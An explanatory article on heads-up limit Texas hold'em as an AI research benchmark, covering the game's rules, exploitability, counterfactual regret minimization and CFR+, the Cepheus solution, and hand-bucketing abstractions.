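# Limit Texas Hold'em as a Benchmark for AI in Games with Hidden Information

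## The rules of the game and the terms used to score play

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a form of poker in which only two people play ("heads-up") and the rules fix the size of every bet and cap the number of raises ("limit"). Each player holds two cards that the other cannot see, so both must decide how much to wager without knowing who is ahead. Computer scientists have used the game for more than twenty years to test methods for making decisions with hidden information, much as they used chess and checkers for games in which both players see the whole board. In January 2015 a group at the University of Alberta published Cepheus, a strategy so close to perfect that a lifetime of play would not be enough to tell the difference. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes that work at length.

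### The rules

A match consists of many hands, and the two players alternate as dealer. Before anyone sees a card, the dealer puts a forced bet called the small blind into the pot, and the other player puts in the big blind, which is twice as large. Without blinds, a player could wait for a pair of aces without losing anything. The examples below use blinds of 5 and 10 units, as in *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012), a paper from a 2005 conference.

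Each player then receives two private cards from an ordinary 52-card deck, and the first round of betting, the preflop, follows. The dealer next turns up three public cards, the flop, which both players can use. The dealer later adds a fourth public card, the turn, and then a fifth, the river. There is another round of betting after each of the flop, turn and river.

A player whose turn it is can fold, call or raise. Folding gives up the hand and the pot. Calling means matching what the other player has put in, and is known as a "check" when there is nothing to match. Raising means matching and then adding one more bet of the fixed size, and the first such move in a round is called a "bet". The fixed size is 10 units in the first two rounds (the small bet, equal to the big blind) and 20 in the last two (the big bet). A call ends the round unless it is the round's first action, in which case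 the other player still gets a turn. Researchers usually exclude folding when there is nothing to match, although it is legal, because checking adds no chips and can never do worse.

The cap is four bets per round. Fort Hays State University's *Texas Hold 'em* lists them as bet, raise, re-raise and cap, after which a player may only call or fold. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) explains that the big blind counts as the first of the four bets in the preflop round, so only three raises remain. The most one player can put into a single hand is 40 + 40 + 80 + 80 = 240 units, or 24 big blinds. In research matches, both players start every hand with enough money to cover that, and their winnings add up from hand to hand, so neither can run out of money during a match.

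The dealer acts first before the flop and last in the other three rounds. According to *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2007), players of the two-handed game adopted this order to reduce the advantage of acting second. The dealer still has some advantage, because in those three rounds they see what the opponent does before deciding.

If neither player folds, the hand ends in a showdown. Both players reveal their private cards, and each makes the best five-card hand available from those two and the five public cards. Hands are ranked in the usual poker order, where a pair beats a high card, two pair beats one pair, and so on up through straights, flushes and full houses. The better hand wins the pot, and equal hands split it.

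### One hand from start to finish

Suppose Ann and Ben are playing each other, and Ann is the dealer. Ann posts 5 units and Ben posts 10. Ann gets the ace and eight of spades, and Ben gets the king and nine of hearts.

Ann acts first and raises to a total of 20. Ben calls, which makes the pot 40. The flop is the king of diamonds, the eight of clubs and the three of spades, so Ben has a pair of kings and Ann has a pair of eights. Ben checks, Ann bets 10, Ben raises to 20 and Ann calls. The pot is 80. The turn is the five of hearts, which helps neither of them. Ben bets 20 and Ann calls, which makes the pot 120.

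The river is the ace of diamonds. Ann now has two pair, aces and eights, and Ben still has only a pair of kings. He checks, she bets 20, and he calls. Ann wins the showdown and collects 160 units. She put in 80 of them herself, so she has won 80 units, or eight big blinds. If the river had not improved Ann's hand, Ben would have won.

If Ben had folded to the last bet, Ann would have won the pot without showing her cards, and he would never have learned whether her hand was better than his. Poker players therefore often cannot check afterwards whether a decision was right.

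### What a player knows

On the turn in the earlier hand, Ben has just bet 20 and Ann must respond. She knows her own two cards, the four public cards and every bet so far. In one possible state of the game, Ben holds the king and nine of hearts and is well ahead. In another, he holds the seven and six of diamonds and has nothing yet, but a four or a nine would give him a straight. Ann would like to fold in the first state and raise in the second, but she cannot tell which one she is in.

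Those two states belong to the same information set, which is the set of all game states that a player cannot distinguish given her own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. Some papers call this an "information state". Ann has seen six cards, which leaves 46, and Ben could hold any two of them, so this information set contains 1,035 states. Ann must play the same strategy in all of them. The full game has about 319 trillion information sets.

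A strategy gives the probability of each legal action at every information set. Because the players alternate seats, a complete player needs one strategy as dealer and another as non-dealer. Some of these probabilities are very small. When Cepheus is the dealer and holds a pair of aces, the best starting hand, it makes the last allowed preflop raise less than 0.01% of the time. It makes that raise most often with a pair of twos, at 0.06%.

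### Why good play has to be random

Bluffing, which means betting a weak hand in the hope that the opponent folds, shows why a strategy needs chance. Suppose that the pot on the river is 120 units, 60 from each player, and that Ann holds either a certain winner or a certain loser, with equal probability. Only she knows which. She may bet 20 or check, and if she bets, Ben may call or fold. If she bets only her winners, Ben can fold to every bet, and if she bets every hand, he can always call. Either way, she breaks even on average. *The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, solves this model for any pot, bet and chance of winning. With these numbers, Ann should bet all her winners and one loser in seven, so that one of her bets in eight is a bluff. Ben has to pay 20 for a chance at the 140 already in the pot, so he breaks even on a call if he wins one time in eight. He therefore does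 equally well by calling and by folding, and Ann averages about 8.6 units a hand whichever he chooses. Ben should fold to one bet in seven. If he folded more often, Ann could profitably bluff with every loser, and if he folded less often, she would do better never to bluff. Both have to mix at random, because if Ben could predict which losers Ann was going to bet, he could call only her bluffs.

### Equilibrium, game value and best response

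Ann's one bluff in seven and Ben's one fold in seven form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. Two-player poker is also zero-sum, meaning that one player's winnings are the other's losses. Such games may have many equilibria with different strategies, but all of them give the players the same average result, called the game value. In the river example, it is about 8.6 units to Ann.

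An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the game value against any opponent, but it isn't designed to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes. A best response does this, because it is the strategy that wins the most against a given fixed strategy. Suppose Ben folds half the time instead of one time in seven. Ann's best response is to bet every hand, winning or losing, which earns her 30 units a hand on average. Her equilibrium strategy would still earn only 8.6.

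The difference between those two figures, about 21.4 units, measures how bad Ben's folding habit is. Researchers call this exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses per hand to its best response, compared with perfect play. It assumes an opponent who knows every probability in the strategy. Real opponents usually win much less because they don't know these probabilities.

### Averaging over the two seats

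Bowling and colleagues used Cepheus to bound the value of the full game at between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand in the dealer's favour. A score from only one seat can therefore be very misleading. A dealer who gives up 80 thousandths per hand through poor play still comes out slightly ahead, and a flawless player in the other seat loses almost 90 to a flawless dealer.

The remedy is to take the average of both seats. Write σ₁ and σ₂ for a player's strategies in the two seats, b₂(σ₁) for the best response from seat 2 to σ₁, b₁(σ₂) for the best response from seat 1 to σ₂, and u₁ and u₂ for the average winnings of whoever sits in each seat. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define exploitability as

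ε(σ) = [ u₂(σ₁, b₂(σ₁)) + u₁(b₁(σ₂), σ₂) ] / 2

The formula is the average of what a best response wins against the strategy from each seat. It does not include the value of the game, which made it useful when it came out in 2011, because nobody yet knew that value. In seat 1, the strategy's shortfall from perfect play is v₁ − u₁(σ₁, b₂(σ₁)), where v₁ is the value of the game to that seat. The shortfall in seat 2 has the same form, with v₂. The game is zero-sum, so v₁ + v₂ = 0 and the strategy's losses are the best response's winnings. Averaging the two shortfalls therefore cancels the values and leaves the formula above.

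A perfect strategy scores zero. Computing the number for the whole of limit hold'em takes some ingenuity, which the same 2011 paper supplied.

### A scale for reading the numbers

The standard unit is mbb/g, or milli-big-blinds per game, which means thousandths of a big blind won or lost per hand. Ann's 80 units in the sample hand equal 8,000 mbb. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues write mb/g, for milliblinds, and Johanson's 2007 thesis uses "millibets", thousandths of a small bet. All three units are the same size because the small bet equals the big blind in limit hold'em.

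A player who folds at every opportunity gives the scale its first landmark. As the dealer this player loses the small blind, half a big blind, or 500 mbb. In the other seat the opponent only has to raise, and the whole big blind is gone, or 1,000 mbb. The average is 750 mbb/g. The other simple players need a computer, and Johanson and colleagues worked out their exploitability exactly:

| Player | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
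| --- | --- |
| Always folds | 750 |
| Always calls | 1,163.48 |
| Calls or raises with equal probability | 2,406.55 |
| Always raises | 3,697.69 |

Always calling is worse than folding every hand because a player who never folds calls every bet an opponent makes with a stronger hand, on all four rounds, while the opponent can stop betting whenever the cards turn bad. Always raising is worse still because it builds the largest possible pots. The best response to it is to fold poor hands early and play good ones for up to 24 big blinds.

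Professionals' rule of thumb, which Johanson and colleagues also quote, is that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g. Johanson's thesis calculates that 50 mbb/g comes to $20 an hour at a table with $10 small bets and 40 hands an hour. This figure measures winnings against weaker players, whereas the scores in the table measure losses to an opponent who knows the strategy completely.

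### Two miniature games

Researchers usually test a new method on much smaller poker games before trying it on limit hold'em, because a computer can quickly find a near-exact equilibrium for the smaller games, which shows whether the method works.

Kuhn poker, from Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, uses a three-card deck. Each player antes one unit and receives one private card, and a hand allows a single bet of one unit. The game has only 12 information sets, but optimal play still includes bluffing, with the second player betting the lowest card one time in three after a pass. Under optimal play, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand.

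Southey and colleagues built Leduc hold'em as a scaled-down Texas hold'em. The deck has six cards in two suits, and each player gets one private card. One public card is dealt between the two betting rounds. Bets are 2 units in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most two bets a round. The game has 288 information sets. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) explains that a player whose card pairs the public one wins the showdown, and otherwise the higher card wins. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) calls the game a standard benchmark for research on poker-playing algorithms and language models.

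## Why two-player limit hold'em became a test problem

By 1997 computer programs had beaten the world champions of checkers and chess, but poker offered a harder test. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has hosted a yearly contest for poker programs since 2006. AAAI named three things that set poker apart on its page for the 2010 event: hidden cards, chance, and the aim of winning as much as possible instead of just winning. The two-player limit game had further advantages as a test problem.

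### What the game demands of a program

The search method that worked for chess fails in poker because some cards are hidden. A chess program can search some moves ahead from the current position and ignore how that position arose. In poker, a player's best play on the river, the last betting round, depends on which hands the opponent is likely to hold, and that depends on how the opponent would have bet each of those hands in earlier rounds. A program therefore cannot work out one part of the game without considering the rest. Bowling and colleagues point out that this even affects the meaning of "solved". In checkers, the term can mean perfect play from every legal position, but that definition does not carry over to poker because a position reached partway through a hand has no single value of its own.

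Checkers has about 10^20 positions, a few hundred times as many as limit hold'em, yet programs mastered it much earlier. The program Chinook first won a game against the checkers champion Marion Tinsley seventeen years before any program won a meaningful match against poker professionals. This gap somewhat exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because sustained work on limit hold'em began only around 2003.

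Because chance affects the result of each hand, a program has to compare average results. Ann won the sample hand only because an ace came on the river, and Ben's earlier bets were sound. The stakes also vary from hand to hand, so a program has to judge whether a call is worth 20 units as well as who is more likely to win. Johanson argues in his thesis that both features make poker more like practical decisions, where outcomes are uncertain and measured in income or cost.

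Bluffing drew mathematicians to poker before there were computers to play it. Émile Borel and John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, both looked for a mathematical reason to bluff. "Real life consists of bluffing," von Neumann said, as Jacob Bronowski later recounted. In the river model with Ann and Ben, arithmetic alone gives the right number of bluffs. A good algorithm should find such bluffs without a programmer writing a rule for them.

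Perfect play has a clear meaning when there are only two players and their interests are exactly opposed. The guarantee of an equilibrium gives researchers a fixed target, and exploitability measures how far a strategy is from it. With more than two players, an equilibrium offers no comparable guarantee. *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) still listed the game-theoretic solution of multiplayer hold'em among the open problems.

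The game also had human experts with strong reasons to play well. The banker Andy Beal played it against a team of professionals in what Johanson's thesis calls the highest-stakes poker cash games ever. In 2007 the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami played Polaris, the University of Alberta's program. According to the university's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, they finished four sessions at stakes of $10 and $20 a combined $395 ahead, with no statistically significant difference in skill. Polaris narrowly won a second match in 2008.

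Finally, the game had a useful size. The table counts information sets after merging hands that differ only in the names of the suits.

| Game | Information sets | What solving it took |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kuhn poker | 12 | Algebra on paper |
| Leduc hold'em | 288 | A modern algorithm on any computer |
| Rhode Island hold'em | 3.94 × 10^6 | Linear programming, in 2005 |
| Heads-up limit hold'em | 1.38 × 10^13 | 900 core-years, in 2015 |
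| Heads-up no-limit hold'em | about 10^160 | Nobody has solved it |

Limit hold'em was the smallest form of poker that people played seriously. It was too big to solve when the work began, but not impossibly big. Rhode Island hold'em, which has one private card each and three betting rounds, is a research game. No-limit hold'em, in which a player may bet any amount up to everything they have, is far too large to solve the same way. Johanson's thesis estimates that writing down one complete strategy for it, at one byte per action, would take 5 × 10^135 yottabytes.

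### Counting the game by hand

Counting the possible situations in limit hold'em is easy because the bets are fixed and neither player can run out of money. The possible betting sequences in one round therefore don't depend on earlier rounds, so the counts for each round can be multiplied together.

Before the flop, the dealer can call and the other player check, or there can be one, two or three raises followed by a call. The first raise can come from the dealer, or from the other player after the dealer has called, so 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 betting sequences lead to the flop. The flop round allows up to four bets, so by the same reasoning it has 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 sequences that lead to the turn. The betting can therefore reach the turn in 7 × 9 = 63 ways. These counts exclude sequences that end in a fold, because a fold ends the hand.

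There are 22,100 possible flops, but suits have no ranking in poker, so only 1,755 are distinct if flops that differ only in the names of the suits count as one. Flops with three different ranks have 286 choices of ranks and five suit patterns (all the same, all different, or two the same with any one of the three cards as the odd one out), which gives 1,430. Flops with a pair have 156 choices of ranks, and the third card either shares a suit with one of the pair or does not, which gives 312. Three of a kind adds 13. Multiplying 1,755 by 63 gives 110,565. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) describes how the Cepheus team split the game into these 110,565 pieces so that separate machines could work on them.

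The number of information sets can be calculated in the same way. By the river, one player has seen two private cards and five public ones, dealt in stages, which can happen in 56,189,515,200 ways. The betting in earlier rounds can have gone in 7 × 9 × 9 = 567 ways, and the river round has ten points at which a player may have to act. Multiplying these gives 3.186 × 10^14 information sets on the river. Johanson adds the three earlier rounds and gets 319,365,922,522,608, so 99.8% of the information sets are on the river. Merging hands that differ only in suit names cuts the total about 23-fold, to 1.38 × 10^13. Before the flop, for instance, this reduces 1,326 starting hands to 169.

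An observer who could see both players' cards would distinguish 3.16 × 10^17 states in which someone has to act. That is about 990 for each information set, which is the number of hands the opponent can hold when a player can see seven cards. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) gives a larger figure, 9.17 × 10^17 states, and the 2011 paper on best responses repeats it, although the 2007 paper's count of information sets agrees with Johanson's. Johanson lists the 5.37 × 10^17 finished hands separately. Including them brings the count to 8.53 × 10^17, so a wider definition of "state" could account for most of the gap but not all. Bowling and colleagues use the smaller figure, which is the one with a published derivation.

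These counts determine how much memory a solution needs. The merged game has 3.59 × 10^13 pairs of an information set and a legal action, and the standard algorithm stores two numbers for each. At eight bytes per number, that takes 523 terabytes. In 2013 Johanson judged that an exact solution was intractable on conventional hardware but might become possible as hardware improved.

### From doubt to a yearly competition

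In 1997 Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote of solving full-scale poker that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so". They had good reason to doubt it. The oldest method lists and compares every strategy that makes no random choices, and even Leduc hold'em has more than 10^86 of those. Koller and colleagues had revived a much more compact method, which describes a strategy by the sequences of actions it produces and finds the equilibrium by linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints. But its memory use still grows with the square of the number of information sets.

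In 2003 Darse Billings and colleagues at the University of Alberta applied linear programming to simplified versions of limit hold'em to create PsOpti, the first competitive poker program based on game theory. Over the next decade, researchers made progress mostly by solving larger and larger simplifications of the same game.

The Annual Computer Poker Competition gave that work a common way to measure progress. It began in 2006 with heads-up limit hold'em as its only game. Littman and Zinkevich report in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* that five teams entered two tournaments with different scoring rules. According to AAAI, the 2007 contest drew 28 teams from 10 countries and added no-limit hold'em, and the University of Alberta donated 34 months of computer time so that the programs could play millions of hands.

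### How counterfactual regret minimization works

The most influential method from those years is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. Two copies of a program play each other. After every pass through the game, they adjust their strategies based on regret, which is how much more a player would have won by acting differently. There are far too many whole strategies to track regret for each one, so Zinkevich and colleagues gave every action at every information set its own regret. They proved that a player's overall regret cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets, so reducing those regrets lowers the limit on overall regret.

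Each pass, or iteration, works as follows:

1. For every action at an information set, calculate what the player would win on average by always taking that action there and otherwise following the current strategy. Subtract what the current strategy wins there.
2. Multiply the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would bring the hand to that point if the player were trying to get there. Ignoring the player's own probability of getting there is what makes the regret "counterfactual".
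3. Add the result to a running total R(I, a) for that information set I and action a.
4. Choose the next strategy by regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to its positive total:

σ(I, a) = R⁺(I, a) / Σ_b R⁺(I, b)

Here R⁺ is the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If no action has a positive total, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

The river model, in which Ann and Ben have each put in 60 units and Ann may bet 20 more, is small enough to work through by hand. To shorten the arithmetic, suppose Ann always bets her winning hands. The remaining decisions are whether Ann bluffs with a losing hand and whether Ben calls a bet, and each starts with a probability of 50%.

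When Ann has a losing hand, she loses 60 by checking. If she bets, she wins 60 when Ben folds and loses 80 when he calls, an average loss of 10. Her half-and-half mixture loses 35, so betting is 25 better than the mixture and checking is 25 worse. She has a losing hand half the time, so the running totals become +12.5 for betting and −12.5 for checking.

Ben faces a bet from a winning hand with probability 1/2 and a bluff with probability 1/4. Calling is worth 1/2 × (−80) + 1/4 × 80 = −20 to him, and folding is worth 3/4 × (−60) = −45. His mixture is worth −32.5, so his totals are +12.5 for calling and −12.5 for folding.

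In the second iteration, each player has only one action with a positive total, so Ann bluffs with every losing hand and Ben calls every bet. Ann loses 80 with each losing hand, when she would have lost 60 by checking, and her total for checking rises by 10. The third iteration goes the same way and leaves her totals at +12.5 for betting and +7.5 for checking. In the fourth, she therefore bluffs with 12.5/20, or 62.5%, of her losing hands.

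At equilibrium, the player bluffs with one in seven losing hands. The strategies swing back and forth, so any one iteration may miss this ratio, but their average over all iterations approaches the equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that if both players' average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by abandoning their average strategy. The bound on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations.

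CFR made larger games solvable because it needs memory only in proportion to the number of information sets. The 2007 paper used it to solve a simplified limit hold'em with 1.65 × 10^12 states, about a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle, in under 14 days on four processors. To save time, the program dealt random cards in each iteration and updated only the 6,378 information sets that those cards could reach. By 2012 the largest solved simplification had 3.8 × 10^10 information sets, but the full game was still more than 300 times larger.

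### What CFR+ changes

Ben's fold total shows a weakness in CFR. Ann bluffs too much at first, which lowers the total to −183 by the fifth iteration. By the seventh she has stopped bluffing, so Ben should fold every time. But each iteration without bluffs adds only 10 to the total, so he keeps calling every time until iteration 26.

Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, removed this delay by resetting any negative total to zero. An action that has long looked bad then comes back into use as soon as it would help. The table compares the two rules in the river model, with everything else the same.

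| Iteration | Ann bluffs (CFR) | Ben folds (CFR) | Ann bluffs (with reset) | Ben folds (with reset) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| 4 | 63% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| 5 | 39% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 13% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 34% | 56% |

CFR+ differs in three other ways. It updates the two players in turn instead of both at once. It goes through the entire game in every iteration, without sampling. It also gives later iterations more weight when it averages the strategies, so iteration 100 counts a hundred times as much as the first.

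Tammelin and colleagues compared CFR+ with CFR on very different kinds of games. In a lopsided version of matching pennies, where each player secretly picks heads or tails, CFR first reached an exploitability of 0.001 after 3,539 iterations and CFR+ after 343. On random games with 1,000 choices for each player, CFR took 510 iterations to reach that level and CFR+ took 83. CFR+ reached 0.0001 on those random games after 331 iterations, while CFR did not reach it within 10,000.

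The evidence that CFR+ is faster than CFR comes mainly from experiments. Tammelin and colleagues proved that CFR+ is sound, but the speed they could guarantee is no better than CFR's. They could only partly explain its advantage, by proving that the new rule performs better when the best action changes over time.

The reset also helps with storage, because many totals under CFR+ are exactly zero and long runs of zeros compress well. Under CFR, the totals for bad actions keep getting more negative and differ from one another, which makes them harder to compress.

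### The computation behind Cepheus

At four-byte precision, the regrets and the average strategy for the full game would have filled 262 terabytes. The team rounded the numbers to integers and sorted the cards so that similar hands were next to each other. The program could then predict each value from its neighbours and store only the error, which shrank the regrets about 13-fold. Rounding too coarsely would have ruined the result, so the team first tried 11 settings on Rhode Island hold'em. Four of them did not reach an exploitability of 1 mbb/g within 2,000 iterations.

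The computation ran on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. One central machine handled play before and on the flop, and the other 199 shared the 110,565 pieces. For each piece, the central machine sent out the probability that each player would reach it with each possible hand, and got back the value of each hand. An iteration took 61 minutes on average. The team ran 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days, using 900 core-years of processing and 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

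Cepheus is the strategy from the last iteration of CFR+, although the proofs for CFR+ cover only the average over iterations. In this game the average was more exploitable, so the team discarded it, and Bowling and colleagues note that the 900 core-years therefore include some unnecessary work. The evidence that Cepheus plays well comes from a separate calculation of its best response, which wins 0.986 mbb/g against it. This is just under 1 mbb/g, the threshold that Bowling and colleagues derived from a lifetime of play for calling the game "essentially" solved.

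The same calculation bounded the dealer's advantage. As dealer, Cepheus wins an average of at least 87.7 mbb/g against any opponent, and as non-dealer it limits any opponent to an average of at most 89.7 mbb/g. Half the difference between these figures is its exploitability, about 1 mbb/g.

Players have long asked whether the dealer should ever begin by calling instead of raising. Cepheus calls 0.06% of the time, and never more than 0.5% with any particular hand, which supports the conventional advice to raise. In the other seat, it folds less than most people do and re-raises more often with low pairs. Other equilibria may play some hands differently, so Cepheus's choices are good evidence about perfect play but not necessarily the only correct ones.

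### After the solution

Two-player limit hold'em lost its main purpose as a contest once it was solved. In September 2015, Waugh (2015) reported in *Call for Participlation* the poker competition steering committee's view that the two- and three-player limit events "have stagnated and are failing to meet their scientific goals". The 2016 competition would keep them only if enough people were interested, while two-player no-limit hold'em was certain to go ahead. The results Waugh (2017) announced in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* were for no-limit hold'em.

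The landmark matches against people also moved to no-limit hold'em. *OpenHoldem*, by Li and colleagues, recounts that DeepStack, from Alberta, beat 10 of 11 professionals at the two-player no-limit game by a statistically significant margin, and that Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, defeated four top specialists. Pluribus later beat professionals at six-player no-limit. *OpenHoldem* provides test programs and scoring methods for the no-limit game. The *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) also uses two-player no-limit hold'em, with both players starting every hand with 200 big blinds.

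*Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) later introduced a CFR variant that beat CFR+ in every game tested. It gives less weight to regrets from early iterations, when both strategies are still poor. Nobody has needed to repeat the Cepheus computation with it, since the answer is already known. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) still called limit hold'em the largest hidden-information game played by people that anyone had solved.

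The main reason to keep using the game is that its solution is known. Researchers can test a new method on a game with more than 10^13 information sets and measure how far the result falls short of perfect play, which is impossible for the whole of no-limit hold'em. Exploitability is the best measure for such a test. Comparing a program's decisions with those of Cepheus can mislead, because a different choice may belong to another equally good equilibrium.

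Researchers still use the game as a test problem. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) includes it among the reference games for new ways of grouping similar hands. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) covers both the limit and no-limit forms in work on a CFR-based solver. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) tests language models on Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and limit hold'em, the hardest of the three.

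It has also become standard in research software. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of hidden-information games for training programs, includes limit hold'em with a fixed list of input features and the four actions of call, raise, fold and check. It supports two to ten players, but the 2015 solution applies only to the two-player game.

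## Grouping hands by strength to make the game smaller

Before 2015 nobody could solve the full game, so most of the top programs in the yearly competition played from the solution of a smaller one, called an abstraction. Their designers made the smaller game by sorting the possible hands into groups called buckets and letting each player see only which bucket their hand is in. During a match, the program looks up the bucket for its cards and chooses its actions with the same probabilities for every hand in that bucket. How well it plays depends on how many buckets the computer can handle and on which hands share one.

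### Merging suits

Before the flop, the ace and eight of spades are worth as much as the ace and eight of hearts. Suits matter at this stage only because two cards of the same suit are more likely to make a flush. The 1,326 starting hands therefore fall into 169 groups: 13 pairs, 78 combinations of two ranks in the same suit, and 78 in different suits. This grouping is lossless, because a player can treat all the hands in a group alike and still play perfectly.

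Suits begin to matter when public cards appear. The 2011 paper on best responses by Johanson and colleagues gives the example of the two of hearts and the two of spades, which are equivalent until a three of spades falls. In the sample hand, the flop was the king of diamonds, the eight of clubs and the three of spades. With two cards to come, Ann's ace and eight of spades could still become a flush if both were spades, but the ace and eight of hearts could not, because they would have needed three more hearts.

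From the flop on, a program has to consider private and public cards together. Treating combinations that differ only by swapping suits as the same leaves 1,286,792 distinct combinations on the flop and 2,428,287,420 on the river. Reducing the number further means grouping hands that a perfect player would sometimes play differently.

### Measuring the strength of a hand

The usual starting point is hand strength (HS), the probability that a hand beats a random opposing hand once all five public cards are out. When Ann reached the river with two pair, aces and eights, Ben could have held any of 990 hands. Sixteen of them made a straight, eleven made three of a kind and six made aces and kings, so 33 hands beat her and four more tied. She beat the other 953, so her hand strength was 953/990, or about 96%.

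In earlier rounds, a program averages this figure over every way the remaining public cards could be dealt. This average is called expected hand strength, or E[HS]. It covers 46 possible river cards on the turn and 2,118,760 sets of five public cards before the flop.

A program that sorts hands by expected hand strength, E[HS], can put hands that good players handle differently in the same bucket. *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Burch and colleagues, 2013) compares two such hands, a pair of sixes and the king and queen of spades, whose expected hand strengths before the flop are 0.633 and 0.634. The sixes usually finish close to that average, but the king and queen almost never do, because the public cards tend to make them either strong or weak.

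Expected squared hand strength, E[HS²], goes some way towards separating them. It squares the final strength before averaging, which gives extra weight to very good outcomes. Suppose one hand always finishes at 0.6, and another finishes at 0.9 half the time and at 0.3 the other half. Both average 0.6. The mean of the squares is 0.36 for the steady hand and (0.81 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.45 for the other. In general,

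E[HS²] = (E[HS])² + Var(HS)

so of two hands with the same average, the one with the more variable outcome scores higher. The measure is still a single number, though, and a hand that always finished at 0.67 would also score about 0.45.

The 2013 paper avoids this problem by keeping the whole distribution of final strengths as a histogram. It compares two histograms by earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other if the bars were piles of earth. Work here means the amount moved times how far it moves. The two measures disagree about which starting hands are alike:

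| Hands compared | Difference in E[HS] | Earth mover's distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair of sixes; king-queen of spades | 0.001 | 5.286 |
| Pair of fours; jack-ten of spades | 0.005 | 6.212 |
| Pair of fours; pair of sixes | 0.063 | 3.101 |
| Jack-ten of spades; king-queen of spades | 0.059 | 3.103 |

Sorting by expected hand strength (E[HS]) would group each pair with a suited hand, while earth mover's distance groups the two pairs together and the two suited hands together.

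Hand strength also assumes that the opponent's cards are random, which is rarely true after several bets. Johanson and colleagues therefore divided the 169 starting hands into eight groups and calculated a hand's chance of winning against each group, which describes the hand more fully than one average. A pair of sixes wins 63% of the time against a random hand but only 18% against the group containing pairs of eights or better. The king and queen of spades win 39% of the time against that group.

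### Turning measurements into buckets

The simplest method is percentile bucketing, which ranks all hands by a measure of strength and cuts the list into equal parts. Designers can also combine two measures, for example by making five groups by E[HS²] and then splitting each in two by E[HS]. Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's competition program, used that combination from 2007 to 2009.

K-means clustering lets the hands themselves determine where the divisions fall. The designer chooses the number of buckets, k, and a way of measuring the distance between two hands. The algorithm then works as follows:

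1. Choose k starting points, called centres.
2. Assign every hand to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the hands assigned to it.
4. Repeat the assignment and the averaging until the buckets stop changing.

The algorithm's result depends on its starting points, so designers run it several times and keep the best grouping. On the river, the algorithm has to sort about 2.4 billion card combinations into between a thousand and a million buckets. The Alberta group made this practical with a geometric shortcut that rules out distant centres without calculating every distance.

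### Why the betting could stay exact

The programs grouped only the cards and kept every check, bet, call and raise, because fixed bet sizes allow few betting sequences. Counting both seats, there are 8 points before the flop where a player may have to act, 70 on the flop, 630 on the turn and 5,670 on the river, for a total of 6,378. The size of an abstraction is the number of buckets in each round multiplied by that round's number of decision points, added up over the four rounds.

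In no-limit hold'em, each additional bet size creates new betting sequences in every later round. *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall*, by Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues, allowed its no-limit programs only three sizes of raise: the size of the pot, ten times the pot, and all the player's remaining chips. Unlike a limit program, a program built this way has to translate any other bet into one it has a strategy for. If an opponent bets five chips into a pot of four, for instance, the program might treat the bet as four and base its later decisions on the wrong pot size.

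### Discarding earlier buckets

If a program sorts hands into ten buckets in each round and remembers them all, its record of a hand by the river is a list of four bucket numbers, such as 3, 9, 9, 2. There are 10,000 possible lists, but only the last number describes the hand's current strength, so most of the memory is used to store how strong the hand was in earlier rounds. Remembering earlier buckets also limits how many the program can use in the early rounds. If it kept all 169 starting hands separate and remembered them to the end, the same memory would leave room for only four new buckets in each later round.

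The alternative is to discard the earlier buckets and sort all hands afresh in each round. Researchers call this imperfect recall. A river bucket takes as much memory as 9 turn buckets or 81 flop buckets, so cutting the river by a tenth pays for much finer groups earlier. Johanson and colleagues built two abstractions of almost exactly equal size:

| Round | Points at which a player may act | Buckets, earlier ones remembered | Buckets, earlier ones discarded |
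| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preflop | 8 | 10 | 169 |
| Flop | 70 | 100 | 9,000 |
| Turn | 630 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| River | 5,670 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Total information sets | | 57,337,080 | 57,331,352 |

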